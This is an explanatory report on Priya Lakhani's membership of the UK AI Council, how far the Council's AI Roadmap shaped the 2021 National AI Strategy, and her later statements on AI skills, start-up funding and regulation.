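# Priya Lakhani, the UK AI Council and the National AI Strategy

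## What was the UK AI Council, and what did Priya Lakhani do on it?

Priya Lakhani is the founder and chief executive of CENTURY Tech, which makes AI learning tools for schools, colleges, universities and employers. From 2019 until June 2023 she was a member of the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the UK government on artificial intelligence. According to her official UK government biography, *Priya Lakhani OBE*, she left her career as a barrister in 2008 to start a fresh cooking-sauce business, whose charitable foundation provided meals and vaccinations in India and Africa and funded several schools. She advised the coalition government on business, became an OBE in 2014, and in 2018 co-founded the Institute for Ethical AI in Education, which works on the ethical use of AI by learners.

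### From a recommendation to a committee

The UK AI Council began as one of eighteen recommendations in the Hall-Pesenti review, an independent review of the UK's AI industry led in 2017 by Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti. Most of the recommendations, which appear in the UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017), concerned data, university places and research. One proposed that ministers work with companies and specialists to set up an AI Council "to help coordinate and grow AI in the UK".

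Ministers took this up in April 2018 in the AI Sector Deal, a package of support from government, industry and universities worth up to £0.95 billion. The UK government's *Industrial Strategy Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal* (2018) promised a Council of "respected leaders in the field from across academia and industry", supported by a new government unit, the Office for AI.

The Council's role seems to have narrowed slightly before it began work. When the AI Sector Deal came out, Out-Law News, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that the Council would include ministers and "oversee implementation" of the deal. A year later, according to the UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019), the Office for AI was responsible for delivering the deal's commitments, and the Council was meant to strengthen the conversation between academia, industry and the public sector.

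The UK government named the Council's members on 16 May 2019 in *Leading experts appointed to AI Council to supercharge the UK's artificial intelligence*. The chair was Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of CognitionX, an online platform that connected companies with AI experts. She had worked with the digital secretary, the business secretary and the Office for AI to choose the other members. ITPro's *Expert appointments boost government's AI Council* reported that the Council had 22 members, including Goldstaub, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Ann Cairns of Mastercard, Paul Clarke of the online grocer Ocado and Sir Mark Walport, head of the public research funder UKRI. Hall joined as the government's AI Skills Champion.

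Lakhani was listed as "Founder of edtech AI platform CENTURY Tech". No other member came from an education technology company, though Alice Webb ran children's and education programming at the BBC. The government did not explain why it chose each member. CENTURY Tech's notice, *CENTURY founder appointed to government’s AI Council*, repeated the official description of the committee and did not mention any specific subject she would work on.

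### Remit and rules

The Council was "non-statutory", meaning that no Act of Parliament had created it or given it powers. It could not compel a department to do anything, but under its terms of reference, departments were to respond to any recommendation at the following meeting. Ministers from its two sponsoring departments, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, were to attend at least once a year.

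The UK government's page on the committee, *AI Council*, listed its aims as dialogue between industry, academia and government; advice on AI policy; sharing research expertise; scanning for new technologies; and work on how the public saw AI. Within these aims, the Council focused on public understanding, AI skills (including the diversity of people who study and work in the field), and safe and lawful ways of sharing data.

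Council members sat "in a personal and voluntary capacity", so Lakhani did not represent CENTURY Tech, though an attendance list shows the company's name beside hers. Members could not use the Council to promote their own private interests or those of connected firms. They were expected to give about two days a quarter and attend most meetings, and they could not send a deputy. A term lasted up to three years, with a presumption against serving more than two terms. Lakhani attended a meeting in September 2022, more than three years after her appointment, and appeared on the final membership list, so she served longer than one term.

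The chair was the Council's main spokesperson. A member who spoke to the media and was identified as a member had to make clear that their views were not necessarily the Council's. Likewise, a paper in the Council's name shows what the group was willing to publish, but Lakhani may not have agreed with all of it.

### How the Council worked

The AI Council first met at Church House in Westminster on 9 September 2019, with sixteen members present, including Lakhani. The agenda drew on individual meetings with members over the summer. According to the minutes of the AI Council (2019), the members agreed on three themes for the near term: data, skills, and "narrative and perception", meaning the stories people hear about AI and what they think of them. Health was to be the subject linking all three.

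Each theme got a working group that people outside the Council could join. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor then at the University of Sheffield, and Martin Tisné of Luminate led the data group. Hall led the skills group. The narrative group had no leader yet, and the Council put off the announcement. The skills discussion was the closest to Lakhani's business. Members considered AI skills in schools and online, visas for foreign specialists, data literacy outside data-heavy jobs, and people who might struggle to keep up with a fast-moving labour market.

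More than 500 people and organisations answered the Council's call for help with the groups. Members held workshops for them at a meeting that December. The meeting was officially informal because a general election was under way and civil servants could only listen and take notes. The skills group discussed online courses and continuing professional development, working more with young people, training teachers in AI-related skills, and whether the apprenticeship levy (a charge on large employers that pays for training) could cover AI. This is the fullest discussion of teaching in the Council's published minutes, but Lakhani was absent and had sent her apologies (AI Council, 2019).

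By the following March, when the AI Council (2020) met two ministers, the groups had projects: a survey of real cases of data sharing, a first piece of work on diversity in AI skills, and a survey of the narratives in circulation. The Council's one-page *Covid-19* (2020) explains that it paused all three groups at the end of March because of the pandemic and switched to weekly crisis meetings, then fortnightly ones from 7 May, before returning to a quarterly schedule in June. It advised on access to finance for start-ups, among other things. The minutes after March 2020 contain no further progress report from the skills or narrative groups.

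In June 2020, officials presented a research and development strategy, a parliamentary inquiry was seeking evidence, and the economy needed a recovery plan. Members of the AI Council repeatedly said they needed their own vision before they could respond usefully to anyone else's, and they agreed to write one with an accompanying "Roadmap" (AI Council, 2020). In September, the council split into breakout groups to discuss how the paper could have the most effect, and by December the chair could report that more than 50 meetings with people in the AI community had gone into it (AI Council, 2020). The result was the AI Roadmap of January 2021, which called for a national AI strategy.

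The government committed to a strategy in March 2021, and the Council's work shifted to advising the officials who were writing it. That month the AI Council (2021) heard about the strategy's scope and discussed how to measure the UK's strength in AI. In May Goldstaub told the AI Council (2021) about a series of "member-led round table discussions" held to inform the text. The AI Council (2021) reviewed the strategy in September, shortly before publication, when it had more than 400 responses to its own survey of the AI community.

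### Lakhani's attendance

The AI Council's published minutes cover thirteen meetings, from its first to its last. Lakhani attended ten and sent apologies for three.

| Meeting | Lakhani | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2019 | Present | Three themes and their working groups |
| 5 December 2019 (informal) | Apologies | Working group workshops |
| 9 March 2020 | Present | Strategic approach to AI; working group updates |
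| 11 June 2020 | Present | Decision to write a vision and roadmap |
| 17 September 2020 | Present | Breakout groups on the AI Roadmap |
| 3 December 2020 | Present | Plans for the Roadmap; industrial strategy |
| 11 March 2021 | Present | Scope of the National AI Strategy |
| 18 May 2021 | Present | Emerging themes of the Strategy |
| 9 September 2021 | Present | The Strategy before publication; copyright |
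| 28 April 2022 | Present | AI Action Plan; AI governance |
| 27 September 2022 | Present | Plans for AI regulation; skills subcommittee |
| 26 April 2023 | Apologies | AI regulation white paper |
| 21 June 2023 | Apologies | Final meeting |

Nine of the ten were consecutive, from March 2020 to September 2022. These nine include every minuted meeting at which the Council planned the Roadmap and discussed the drafting of the National AI Strategy. She then missed both meetings in 2023. The April minutes of the AI Council (2023) and the June minutes of the AI Council (2023) give no reason for her absence or anyone else's.

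Lakhani attended ten of the thirteen minuted meetings, a solid record for this committee. Goldstaub, Hall, Clarke and Rachel Dunscombe of the NHS Digital Academy attended all thirteen, while Sir Adrian Smith, head of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, attended three. The count excludes the crisis meetings of spring 2020 and an informal meeting on 8 April 2022, any of which Lakhani may have attended.

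### What the minutes can prove

The Council's terms of reference required summaries of its meetings to reflect discussion "on a non-attributable basis", unless a conflict of interest had to be recorded. None of the thirteen summaries records a conflict. A typical sentence therefore begins with "Members noted" or "Members discussed", and readers can learn who attended, what they discussed and what they agreed, but not who spoke or objected.

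Lakhani was one of eleven members on the council's one-hour video call of 28 April 2022. The first item was the AI Action Plan, a government document that would report progress on the National AI Strategy. According to the minutes (AI Council, 2022), members proposed that the document put "spotlights" on particular uses of AI, with education as the example. The minutes do not record who suggested education, though it is tempting to assume it was Lakhani, who ran a company that sold AI to schools.

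Attributing the suggestion to Lakhani would still be a guess. Hall, the Skills Champion, was on the same call, and anyone there could have mentioned schools as an example of something the public cares about. "Members" could mean several speakers, or one whom nobody contradicted. The chair had also just summarised the informal meeting of 8 April, where the Council had discussed the plan, so the idea may have been nearly three weeks old. The record shows that Lakhani attended a meeting at which members suggested a spotlight on education, but not which members suggested it.

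The same problem comes up with the meeting of 3 December 2020, when members questioned Alok Sharma, the business secretary. They asked about the role of the skills system in the government's plans for science, and about changes to two tax schemes for people who invest in young companies. An education entrepreneur like Lakhani might well have asked either question, but so might several of the other people there.

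Members' names occasionally appear in the minutes when they had a specific job to report on. Examples include the three working group leaders of 2019 and, at that December meeting, David Lane, a robotics professor who summarised the issues raised by a bill on national security and investment, and Hall, who gave an update on research into data stewardship. Lakhani's name appears in the thirteen sets of minutes only in the attendance lists and notes of apologies. This is mild evidence that she did not present a project at a minuted meeting, but it does not show how much she contributed to discussion.

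The minutes also do not rule out a larger role for Lakhani elsewhere. They do not name the leader of the narrative group, the ordinary members of any working group, or the members who led the 2021 round tables. In September 2022 the AI Council (2022) agreed to set up a subcommittee on skills, an obvious place for someone with Lakhani's background, but the minutes do not list who joined.

When the Roadmap came out, the University of Southampton's *Dame Wendy Hall welcomes new UK AI Council Roadmap* (2021) said that Hall had "contributed significantly" to it. This claim from outside the minutes comes from Hall's employer, but it does link her to a specific piece of work. Lakhani's official biography and her company's announcement mention her appointment but make no comparable claim for her.

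## What did the AI Roadmap recommend, and how much of it entered the National AI Strategy?

The AI Council published the AI Roadmap on 6 January 2021. Its *Executive summary* (2021) sets out 16 recommendations, but mainly called for the government to write a national AI strategy to rank them and set a timetable. Ministers committed to a strategy about nine weeks later and published it that September. They adopted the individual recommendations much more selectively. Several became promises to continue existing work or to study a problem, and the strategy left out a few proposals, including an online academy for AI and a Public Interest Data Bill.

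### How the Council wrote it

When the AI Council agreed in June 2020 to write its own vision, officials at the meeting considered how government might receive it and mentioned ministers' stated priorities: jobs and growth, inequality, and "levelling up", the Johnson government's phrase for spreading prosperity beyond London and the South East. The finished AI Roadmap fits those priorities closely. It cites levelling up as a reason to fund regional research, expand university places and retrain adults.

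The *AI Roadmap* lists Lakhani among the AI Council's 20 members. The Council wrote that the text reflected its own views and those of more than 100 other experts, and it thanked 32 outside contributors by name. Several of them specialised in computing education. Simon Peyton Jones chaired the National Centre for Computing Education (NCCE), which supports computing teachers, Philip Colligan ran Raspberry Pi, and Julia Adamson was director of education at the British Computer Society. They, as well as Lakhani, could have shaped the passages on schools.

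### Two messages and four pillars

The AI Council advised the government to "double down" on its recent investment in AI and to prepare for disruption, planning for the next 10 to 50 years. Most of the Roadmap's advice follows from the first recommendation. The Council wrote that in most areas the UK needed to build on the best of what it had already funded, and that the Roadmap pointed in new directions only "in a small number of important areas".

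The recommendations fall under four pillars:

- research, development and innovation;
- skills and diversity;
- data, infrastructure and public trust;
- adoption across the economy, including health, climate and defence.

(The web version of the summary counts three pillars and treats adoption as a final section.)

The Council compared spending in other countries, citing €3.1 billion committed by Germany up to 2025 and €1.5 billion pledged by France up to 2022. It gave no equivalent figure for the UK, which made it hard to judge later whether the government had followed its call to "double down".

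### The skills proposals

The skills pillar begins with the AI Council's call for a ten-year programme for specialists, made up of research fellowships, PhDs across many disciplines, industry-led Masters courses, and level 7 apprenticeships, which are at the same level as a Masters degree. The Council judged that unmet demand would justify five to ten times as many places as the Hall-Pesenti review had proposed in 2017. The Roadmap attributes this range to "current numbers" but does not show the calculation.

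The Council wanted every child to leave school with a basic sense of how AI works. As well as coding and mathematics, this meant knowing what questions to ask about an AI product, what risks to look for and what opportunities it might offer. Over time, AI would become a specialist subject and also enter computer science, citizenship and other lessons. The Council thought this might take a decade, and in the meantime it wanted the government to back the best existing enrichment schemes.

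The AI Roadmap put teachers first because they could not explain AI without understanding it. The Council proposed training all teachers, in every subject, by a clear deadline. The NCCE would supply AI materials for every Key Stage (age band) of the school curriculum, along with data sets for teachers to use in exercises.

The AI Roadmap made two main suggestions for adults. The first was to extend businesses' research and development tax relief to cover some kinds of retraining, including in AI. The second was an online academy that would start with entry-level courses and ideally offer qualifications that people could take from job to job. It would also provide materials for teachers and help to inform public debate about AI.

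These recommendations concern teaching people about AI, whereas CENTURY Tech uses AI to teach. The Council did not recommend that schools buy AI learning tools, and a school could have carried out the whole skills pillar without buying a product like Lakhani's. The Council came closest to such a recommendation when it said that AI should be part of "new ways of doing other subjects such as geography or history".

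### Start-up funding, the Turing Institute and a data bill

The AI Council said that a funding gap at "series B+" made it hard for AI companies to stay under UK ownership. The term covers series B and later investment rounds, when a company is typically trying to expand a business that already works. The Council suggested that the government consider supporting companies at this stage, so that they could accept foreign investment and still remain in the UK. The Roadmap does not give the size of the gap or cite a source for it.

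The Alan Turing Institute has a "central place" in the AI Roadmap, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Council advises government to do artificial intelligence moonshots*. The Council wanted long-term public funding for the institute and suggested making it the headquarters of a network of regional centres. The institute's chief executive, Sir Adrian Smith, was a Council member, which is a reason to read the praise with some care. But the same passage also criticises the institute's original membership model for shutting out excellent research teams elsewhere in the UK.

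The Public Interest Data Bill was the most radical idea in the Roadmap, and the Council suggested it tentatively. Data law mostly protects people as individuals, for example through consent, while technology companies make money from data about whole groups. The Council thought this mismatch damaged public trust. A bill could require transparency about automated decisions, give the public a right to meaningful input, and provide for sanctions. It was not one of the 16 recommendations, though it would have given legal force to recommendation 9, on public scrutiny.

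### From the Roadmap to the Strategy

The digital secretary, Oliver Dowden, announced on 11 March 2021 that the government would publish a national AI strategy that year. He joined the Council's meeting the same day, and members heard that they would play "a leading role in informing" the strategy, according to the AI Council's *Minutes* (2021). Ministers made a weaker commitment in public, promising in the UK Government's *New strategy to unleash the transformational power of Artificial Intelligence* to "consider" the Council's recommendations alongside input from industry, academia and civil society. Goldstaub, the Council's chair, said in the same announcement that members were "thrilled" to see the Roadmap's key recommendation taken forward.

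The members' round tables came next. The AI Council's *Minutes* (2021) record that by 18 May officials could present the Strategy's emerging themes and the Council was planning a survey. According to the OECD's catalogue entry for the *AI Ecosystem Survey Summary Report*, the Turing Institute ran the survey online in June for people who researched, developed, worked with or used AI. More than 400 replied.

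Officials used three of the results in the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021):

- 81% of respondents agreed that there were significant barriers to recruiting and retaining top AI talent in their field in the UK.
- 18% agreed that the current workforce had enough training in AI skills available to it.
- 72% agreed that the government should take steps to increase "buyer confidence and AI capability".

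These figures show what people in the field wanted, and those people stood to benefit from more support for it. The third result is also not fully independent of the Roadmap. "Buyer confidence and AI capability" is the wording of recommendation 11, so the survey appears to have asked respondents whether they agreed with something the Council had already proposed.

The Council saw the Strategy's structure on 9 September. The AI Council's *Minutes of the Previous Meeting* (2021) record that the Office for AI's deputy head of strategy thanked members for their "central role in gathering evidence". Members discussed the Strategy's timing and how it would interact with the Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets. The government published the Strategy on 22 September.

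### What the Strategy took up

The Strategy is a ten-year plan with three pillars. The first is investing in the people, data, computing power and finance that the AI sector needs over the long term. The second is spreading the benefits of AI to every sector and region, and the third is governing AI effectively. The Strategy groups its actions by deadline into the next three months, the next six months, and twelve months or more.

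Many of those actions are reviews, consultations or further plans. The UK Government promised a white paper on AI regulation, a study of the UK's computing needs and research into why companies adopt AI. It also announced a National AI Research and Innovation Programme but did not say how much it would cost. The headline figure of £2.3 billion covered investment since 2014. *Innovation and opportunity* (Kazim, Almeida and colleagues, 2021) describes the Strategy as primarily a "signalling" document, and the shortage of new money supports that interpretation.

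The table compares six of the Roadmap's recommendations, and the proposed bill, with the actions in the Strategy.

| Roadmap proposal | Outcome | Matching action in the Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Make the Turing Institute truly national, with assured long-term funding | Adopted in part | The institute becomes the hub of a national network; no long-term funding guarantee |
| 4. Ten-year programme of high-level AI skills | Adopted in part | Continued support for existing fellowships, PhDs, Masters and conversion courses; no five- to tenfold increase |
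| 6. AI and data literacy for everyone, with an online academy | Adopted in part | Support for the NCCE's AI programmes for children, careers guidance and short courses for adults; no academy |
| 9. Public scrutiny of automated decisions | Adopted in part | Research towards a transparency standard for algorithms in government; no new right to public input |
| 12. Support for AI start-ups, including funds | Adopted in part | A study of funding gaps, due in autumn 2022, and a review of computing needs |
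| 15. AI for defence and security | Adopted | A Defence AI Strategy and a new Defence AI Centre |
| Public Interest Data Bill | Absent | No bill; a separate consultation covered compulsory transparency for public sector algorithms |

The government took up most of the subjects the Council raised, but on a smaller scale than the Council recommended. This is clearest in skills, where the Strategy leaves out the online academy, the tax relief for retraining and the training programme for all teachers.

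Officials also changed the emphasis of the schools proposals. The UK Government credited the Roadmap with the idea that children should "explore and be amazed by the potential of AI". But the Council's passage on schools is about children knowing enough to question an AI product and spot its risks, and it doesn't mention amazement. Those skills are harder to teach and would have required the trained teachers that the Strategy left out.

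### Influence or coincidence?

A House of Lords committee had asked for a strategy before the Council did. Its 2020 report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, called for a new Cabinet committee whose first task would be to "commission and approve a five year strategy for AI". The UK Government replied in *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the Roadmap echoed the Lords committee's messages.

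The two calls were not entirely separate, either. Ministers addressed that response to Lord Clement-Jones, one of the 32 outside contributors the Roadmap thanks. One detail, the strategy's ten-year length, does favour the Council, which wanted investment for "a decade and beyond", while the Lords wanted a five-year strategy.

Some of the matching actions were under way before the Roadmap was published. The Ministry of Defence had announced its AI strategy in 2020, so the one clear "adopted" in the table is weak evidence of the Council's influence. Officials traced the work on algorithmic transparency to the National Data Strategy of September 2020. The PhD places and conversion courses were also existing programmes. The Council's influence is hard to judge partly because of what it chose to recommend. A committee that mainly advises the government to do more of what it is already doing will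 look influential whenever the government carries on.

The Strategy's treatment of the start-up funding gap is the best evidence of the Roadmap's direct influence. The UK Government cited the Roadmap by name, repeated its point about series B and UK ownership, and promised to investigate. The government's plan for the Turing Institute is also close to the Council's. The Council had suggested a "headquarters and convenor" for a national network, and the government described a "hub" that would convene and coordinate one.

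The technology minister, Philp (2021), said in *Minister Chris Philp's speech at the AI Summit* that the Strategy "wouldn't have been possible" without the Council, but he said the same of colleagues across government and many people in his audience. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute wrote that the Strategy "owes enormously" to the Roadmap's 16 recommendations, but it supported this with the government's own acknowledgement. The University of Birmingham (2021) traced the Strategy to the 2017 review and said the Roadmap built on that review to make an explicit case for a national strategy. That account fits the evidence better. The Council probably helped to turn a set of existing programmes into a single plan, but had less success in expanding it.

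### How each document treats safety

The Roadmap treats safety mainly as a condition for public trust and wider use. The AI Council proposed a "moonshot", an ambitious, high-risk research programme, to develop methods for "safe, ethical, explainable and reproducible AI", where "explainable" means that people can understand a system's decisions. The Council expected these methods to speed up adoption in many sectors. It also warned that automating public services could endanger the human rights of the poorest people, and wanted independent ethics committees to consider the effects.

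The Strategy covers similar topics, with plans for technical standards and independent checks on AI systems. Unlike the Roadmap, it also discusses "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", which the UK Government wrote that it took seriously. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, and a "non-aligned" system is one whose goals conflict with what people want.

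The government said it was focusing first on existing systems, but it also planned actions in response to the concern about AGI. Within six months, it would set up ways to scan for developments relevant to AI safety. The Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks, and officials would consult national security and defence experts and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophic risks.

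The Roadmap never mentions AGI or the possibility that an advanced system might pursue its own goals, even though the Council urged the government to plan up to 50 years ahead. The omission is a little surprising, because the outside contributors included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had long warned about losing control of advanced AI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, a company founded to build AGI. The published record does not show who brought the subject into the Strategy.

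### The AI Action Plan of 2022

The government had promised "detailed and measurable plans" for the first stage of the Strategy by the end of 2021. The AI Action Plan came out on 18 July 2022, and the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2022) page describes it as an outline of each department's activities. According to the AI Standards Hub's *National AI strategy* (2022), the plan reported progress that included new funding for postgraduate AI skills, the publication of the Defence AI Strategy and an emerging approach to regulation.

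The lawyer Tom Whittaker, in *UK's National AI Strategy and governance*, found that a lot had happened on governance, much of it with tangible results, but that it was "not straightforward" to match the outcomes in the AI Action Plan to the actions in the Strategy. The government had said in 2021 that it would regularly publish numerical indicators so that people could hold it to account, but ten months later it was still developing them.

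## What has Lakhani said about AI skills, investment and competitiveness in the UK?

Lakhani set out her views on AI policy most fully on 15 May 2023, in evidence to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI (APPG AI), an informal group of MPs and peers. She argued that the UK creates good AI start-ups but loses much of their growth to the United States, and that it needs more skilled people and more investment outside the richest regions. Some of her proposals could increase sales of her company's AI learning tools.

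The group had asked what the UK's industrial strategy for AI should be. Big Innovation Centre's record of the session, *Industrial Policy & Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives Lakhani's statement under her name, unlike the AI Council's minutes. She was still a Council member but appeared as chief executive of CENTURY Tech.

### Apprentices for start-ups

Lakhani said that start-ups find it hard to take on people with no experience of working in the industry. She suggested giving large technology companies in the UK a "further incentive" to hire apprentices. A third of these apprentices leave within two to three years, she said, and start-ups then "sweep them all up". The large company would do the training, and the start-up would get an engineer who already knew the work. (The rapporteur's summary in the same document says that start-ups would absorb "the remaining" apprentices, which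 confuses the people who leave with the people who stay.)

The idea has some economic logic. A company with ten staff can't spare an engineer to teach a beginner as easily as a large one can. Employers also tend to spend too little on skills that workers can take to a competitor, which is a common argument for subsidising training.

But Lakhani gave no source for the figure of a third, and the scheme depends on it. If she was right, the government would have to support three apprentices for every one who reached a start-up. It would also pay for some apprentices whom the companies would have hired anyway. If that were true of half of them, for example, 100 subsidies would produce 50 extra apprentices, about 17 of whom would move to start-ups, or roughly six subsidies for each one. The other 33 would still be trained, but they wouldn't work for the companies Lakhani wanted to help.

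She also assumed that everyone who left would join a start-up. After three years at a large technology company, an apprentice could go to a bank or a bigger competitor, and either could probably pay more. Start-ups can offer shares and more responsibility, which some people will prefer. The large companies would have a reason to raise the pay of their best apprentices, or to make people who left early repay their training costs. Start-ups might then get mostly the people the large companies least wanted to keep.

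Lakhani did not say who would pay, or whether the incentive would be a grant, a tax break or a change to the apprenticeship levy. A company that expects to lose a third of its trainees will want compensation, which would probably come from taxpayers. There was a precedent for sharing the cost. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the same meeting that the government would fund three scholarships on AI conversion courses for each one that industry funded. For Lakhani's purpose, a payment when an apprentice moved to a start-up would be better targeted than a subsidy for hiring apprentices.

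More recent evidence supports her view that the UK has too few AI specialists. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 said the country needed to train tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030, according to the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *The need to invest in AI skills in schools*. This estimate covers the whole economy, so it doesn't show how many of these people start-ups need or how many of the jobs an apprentice could do.

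As well as a lack of training places, the obstacles may include students' low awareness of AI courses and poor opinion of AI careers. Zoe Webster, BT's AI director, told the APPG AI about research BT published in 2022. It found that 59% of higher education students had not known about AI courses when making their choices, and 38% thought AI careers were dull and solitary.

### Start-up funding and the regions

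Lakhani told the APPG AI that the UK had a "mid-market crisis", in which British founders build promising companies and then sell them to larger American ones, so the fastest growth happens in the United States. The AI Roadmap had made a similar point about companies that struggle to raise money to expand.

Lakhani had been asking for more help for start-ups since the start of the pandemic. Around late March 2020, she wrote *Why the future of Britain’s startups hangs in the balance* for City AM, criticising the government's emergency loan scheme. A company qualified only if it could have got an ordinary loan before the crisis, which ruled out most young start-ups. She wanted a parallel scheme that let investors offer loans on easy terms as well as buy shares. She also asked the Treasury to double research and development tax credits and approve them faster.

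City AM reported on 4 May 2020 that Lakhani had called the Future Fund, a government scheme for start-ups, "a bad deal" for founders.

By 2023, Lakhani was talking more about where AI funding went. She asked for tax breaks, grants and easier access to capital for AI companies in the regions, without saying how much these should cost. Her most specific complaint was about Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. She said that most companies applying for its grants pay a professional grant writer, who takes a third of the money on average. She said her own company refused to do this because she thought it was wrong.

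She also gave no source for the figure of one third. If it is roughly right, a simpler application process could help small companies at little public cost, and would be easier to introduce than most of her other ideas.

Lakhani also wanted AI innovation hubs inside universities, modelled on the start-up programmes Wayra and Techstars. These programmes typically give a young company a little money in exchange for shares. They also provide legal and staffing advice and help founders pitch to investors. Lakhani insisted that the hubs be run in person, especially in cities with few technology entrepreneurs.

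Lakhani's largest regional proposal was an "MIT of the North", which the UK 2070 Commission, an inquiry into regional inequality, had called for in November 2019. It would build on northern England's strengths in advanced manufacturing, energy, health innovation and digital technology. She acknowledged that the Commission's paper did not specifically mention AI, but thought AI would clearly become part of the digital work. She called on the government to look at the idea urgently.

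Some evidence supports putting start-ups close to universities. *Start ups and Scale ups in UK Technology Sectors* (2025) cites American research which found that patents from companies near top research universities received significantly more citations from later inventors than the universities' own patents. But a top American university is very different from a new incubator in a city with few founders, where Lakhani thought the hubs mattered most.

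Jeremy Silver, head of the technology innovation centre Digital Catapult, told the same session that fewer than 5% of the UK's early-stage AI companies focused on areas such as manufacturing, aerospace and defence. Investors preferred financial technology, consumer products and digital health, where returns were quicker and more certain. A hub in a manufacturing town could therefore fill up with companies that had little to do with manufacturing, and might not help local industry.

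Before the meeting, the APPG AI surveyed its community about how to spread the benefits of AI across the regions. Training programmes for local workers got 62% of the vote, regional research centres 29%, and financial incentives for companies 10%. The result is very weak evidence that the community rejects Lakhani's tax breaks, because Big Innovation Centre does not give the number of respondents, and every percentage in the survey would fit a total of 21.

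Her broader concern about the regions still has support. The University of Salford's *Expert comment* on the appointment of a new AI minister in 2026 said that the places least equipped to adapt to AI are often the most exposed to it.

### Jobs, schools and public understanding

In her 2023 evidence, Lakhani said she expected generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, to cause "significant disruption" to the jobs market. She called it "a question of when, rather than if". Her example was IBM, which had announced two weeks earlier that it would pause hiring for roles that AI could do. She also said economic pressure had made companies focus on costs, which suggests AI may not have been IBM's only reason.

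In summer 2022, Lakhani told a columnist for The Times and The Sunday Times that the country needed "a long term plan for education" so that young people would have the skills for the jobs of 2030 (quoted in CENTURY Tech, *Our Founder CEO Priya Lakhani’s interview with The Times*, 2022). By May 2023, about six months after the launch of ChatGPT, she thought a long-term plan was too slow and that "a far more urgent plan is required".

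Lakhani asked the government to look at whether the national curriculum taught children the skills they would need after leaving school. She didn't propose particular lessons or say what schools should drop to make room. She mainly argued that everyone had to become "better consumers of AI", partly because of deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio made with AI).

She also wanted "a national academy or a national program" to explain to the public what AI is and how it works. The Roadmap had proposed an online academy, which the government had not taken up, and this is the clearest match between her public views and a specific Roadmap proposal. At the APPG AI, Webster credited the idea to the Council, while Lakhani made her case without mentioning the Council.

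On 8 January 2019, Lakhani told the House of Commons Education Committee that the government did not understand AI in education (*Oral evidence*, 2019). According to Tes' *Mobile technology will destroy high stakes assessment*, she predicted that apps recording each pupil's skills would arrive within 12 to 18 months and that these digital CVs would "destroy" high-stakes exams. In her 2023 evidence, she still treated GCSE courses as a normal way to compare schools. According to the speaker profile *Priya Lakhani*, her 2020 book *Inadequate* criticised modern education and proposed reforms that used AI.

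She has also addressed the APPG AI about education. CENTURY Tech's undated notice *CENTURY founder addresses parliamentary group on AI* says the session covered teaching and assessment but does not report her arguments.

Lakhani (2025) argued in *This is how kids should be learning with AI*, a TED talk released that December, that people can mistake getting quick answers from AI for learning. In her view, students retain knowledge when they have to work for it, so developers should design AI that challenges them. In 2023 she had mainly wanted people to recognise misleading AI content, but by 2025 she was also worried about accurate answers that came too easily.

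### Ministers, regulation and AI risk

Lakhani's best-known request of government was for a dedicated AI minister. In an August 2019 City AM article, *Why Britain needs a minister for AI*, she complained that the ministers for small business and digital policy had too many other duties. She pointed to the United Arab Emirates, which already had an AI minister, and wanted Boris Johnson to appoint someone from industry. She wrote that the AI Council got "a fair hearing", but that the government also needed a technology expert at its most senior level.

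In May 2023 she told the APPG AI that she was "thrilled" to have a minister focused on AI, although that minister, Camrose, held a junior post. Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) reports that the UK got its first cabinet-level AI minister on 20 July 2026. The job went to Kanishka Narayan, an MP who had already held a junior technology post, rather than to an outsider from business. The seven years between her article and the appointment make it hard to credit the article with the change.

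Lakhani has consistently favoured regulation that leaves room for new products. According to the 2019 article, preparing for disruption did not mean "regulating disruptive tech out of existence". iGlobal News reported that she later helped Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, with a review of technology regulation, working on digital technology with Matt Clifford. The chancellor accepted all nine recommendations in the March 2023 Budget. Lakhani picked out two of them for the APPG AI: a sandbox, where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision, and better access for industry to public data.

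Lakhani has said little about AI risk beyond deepfakes, lost jobs and poor learning. She does not discuss catastrophic accidents or loss of human control over advanced systems in her evidence or articles, though the National AI Strategy raised the long-term risk in 2021. Baroness Shields, another witness in May 2023, told the APPG AI that developers could not explain some of their models' behaviour and called for a common regulatory framework. Webster wanted to give the government's five AI principles a basis in law.

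Lakhani said that becoming better consumers was "the only way to safeguard" people from the harms of AI while regulation caught up. This seems too strong. Education can help someone question a suspicious video, but it does much less for a job applicant rejected by an employer's software, who never chose the product and may not know the employer used it.

There is no sign that she publicly took a position on the AI Opportunities Action Plan or reacted to the Roadmap or the Strategy when they came out. She may have said more about risk in broadcasts and speeches. Champions Speakers' *Priya Lakhani* lists her as a contributor to the BBC's AI Decoded from 2023 and advertises her talks on AI regulation and ethics.

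### What CENTURY Tech could gain

CENTURY Tech has a large stake in education policy. In early 2023, the journalist Hill reported in *CEO’s mission to make AI a force for good in classrooms* that 74% of further education colleges had adopted its platform and that apprenticeship training providers used its assessments. The company had raised £22 million from investors and lost £16.5 million since it was founded. Lakhani said it needed no further funding rounds and was on the way to breaking even.

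In 2019, Lakhani told MPs that her firm had done more business abroad in 14 days than in five years in the UK, according to Education Business' *Some schools using 10 year old computers, education committee hears*. She blamed her difficulties selling to schools on England's "fragmented" system and asked the Department for Education for a "coherent response" to education technology.

Her proposals would affect the company in different ways:

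| Proposal | Possible benefit to CENTURY Tech |
|---|---|
| Government use of live data from AI companies | Direct: it could supply education data |
| Industry access to public data | Possible, if the data helped it improve its products |
| More technology apprentices | Possible: more users for its assessments, and trained engineers to hire |
| Curriculum review | Possible: schools might need new materials |
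| National AI academy | Uncertain: it could win work or face a free competitor |
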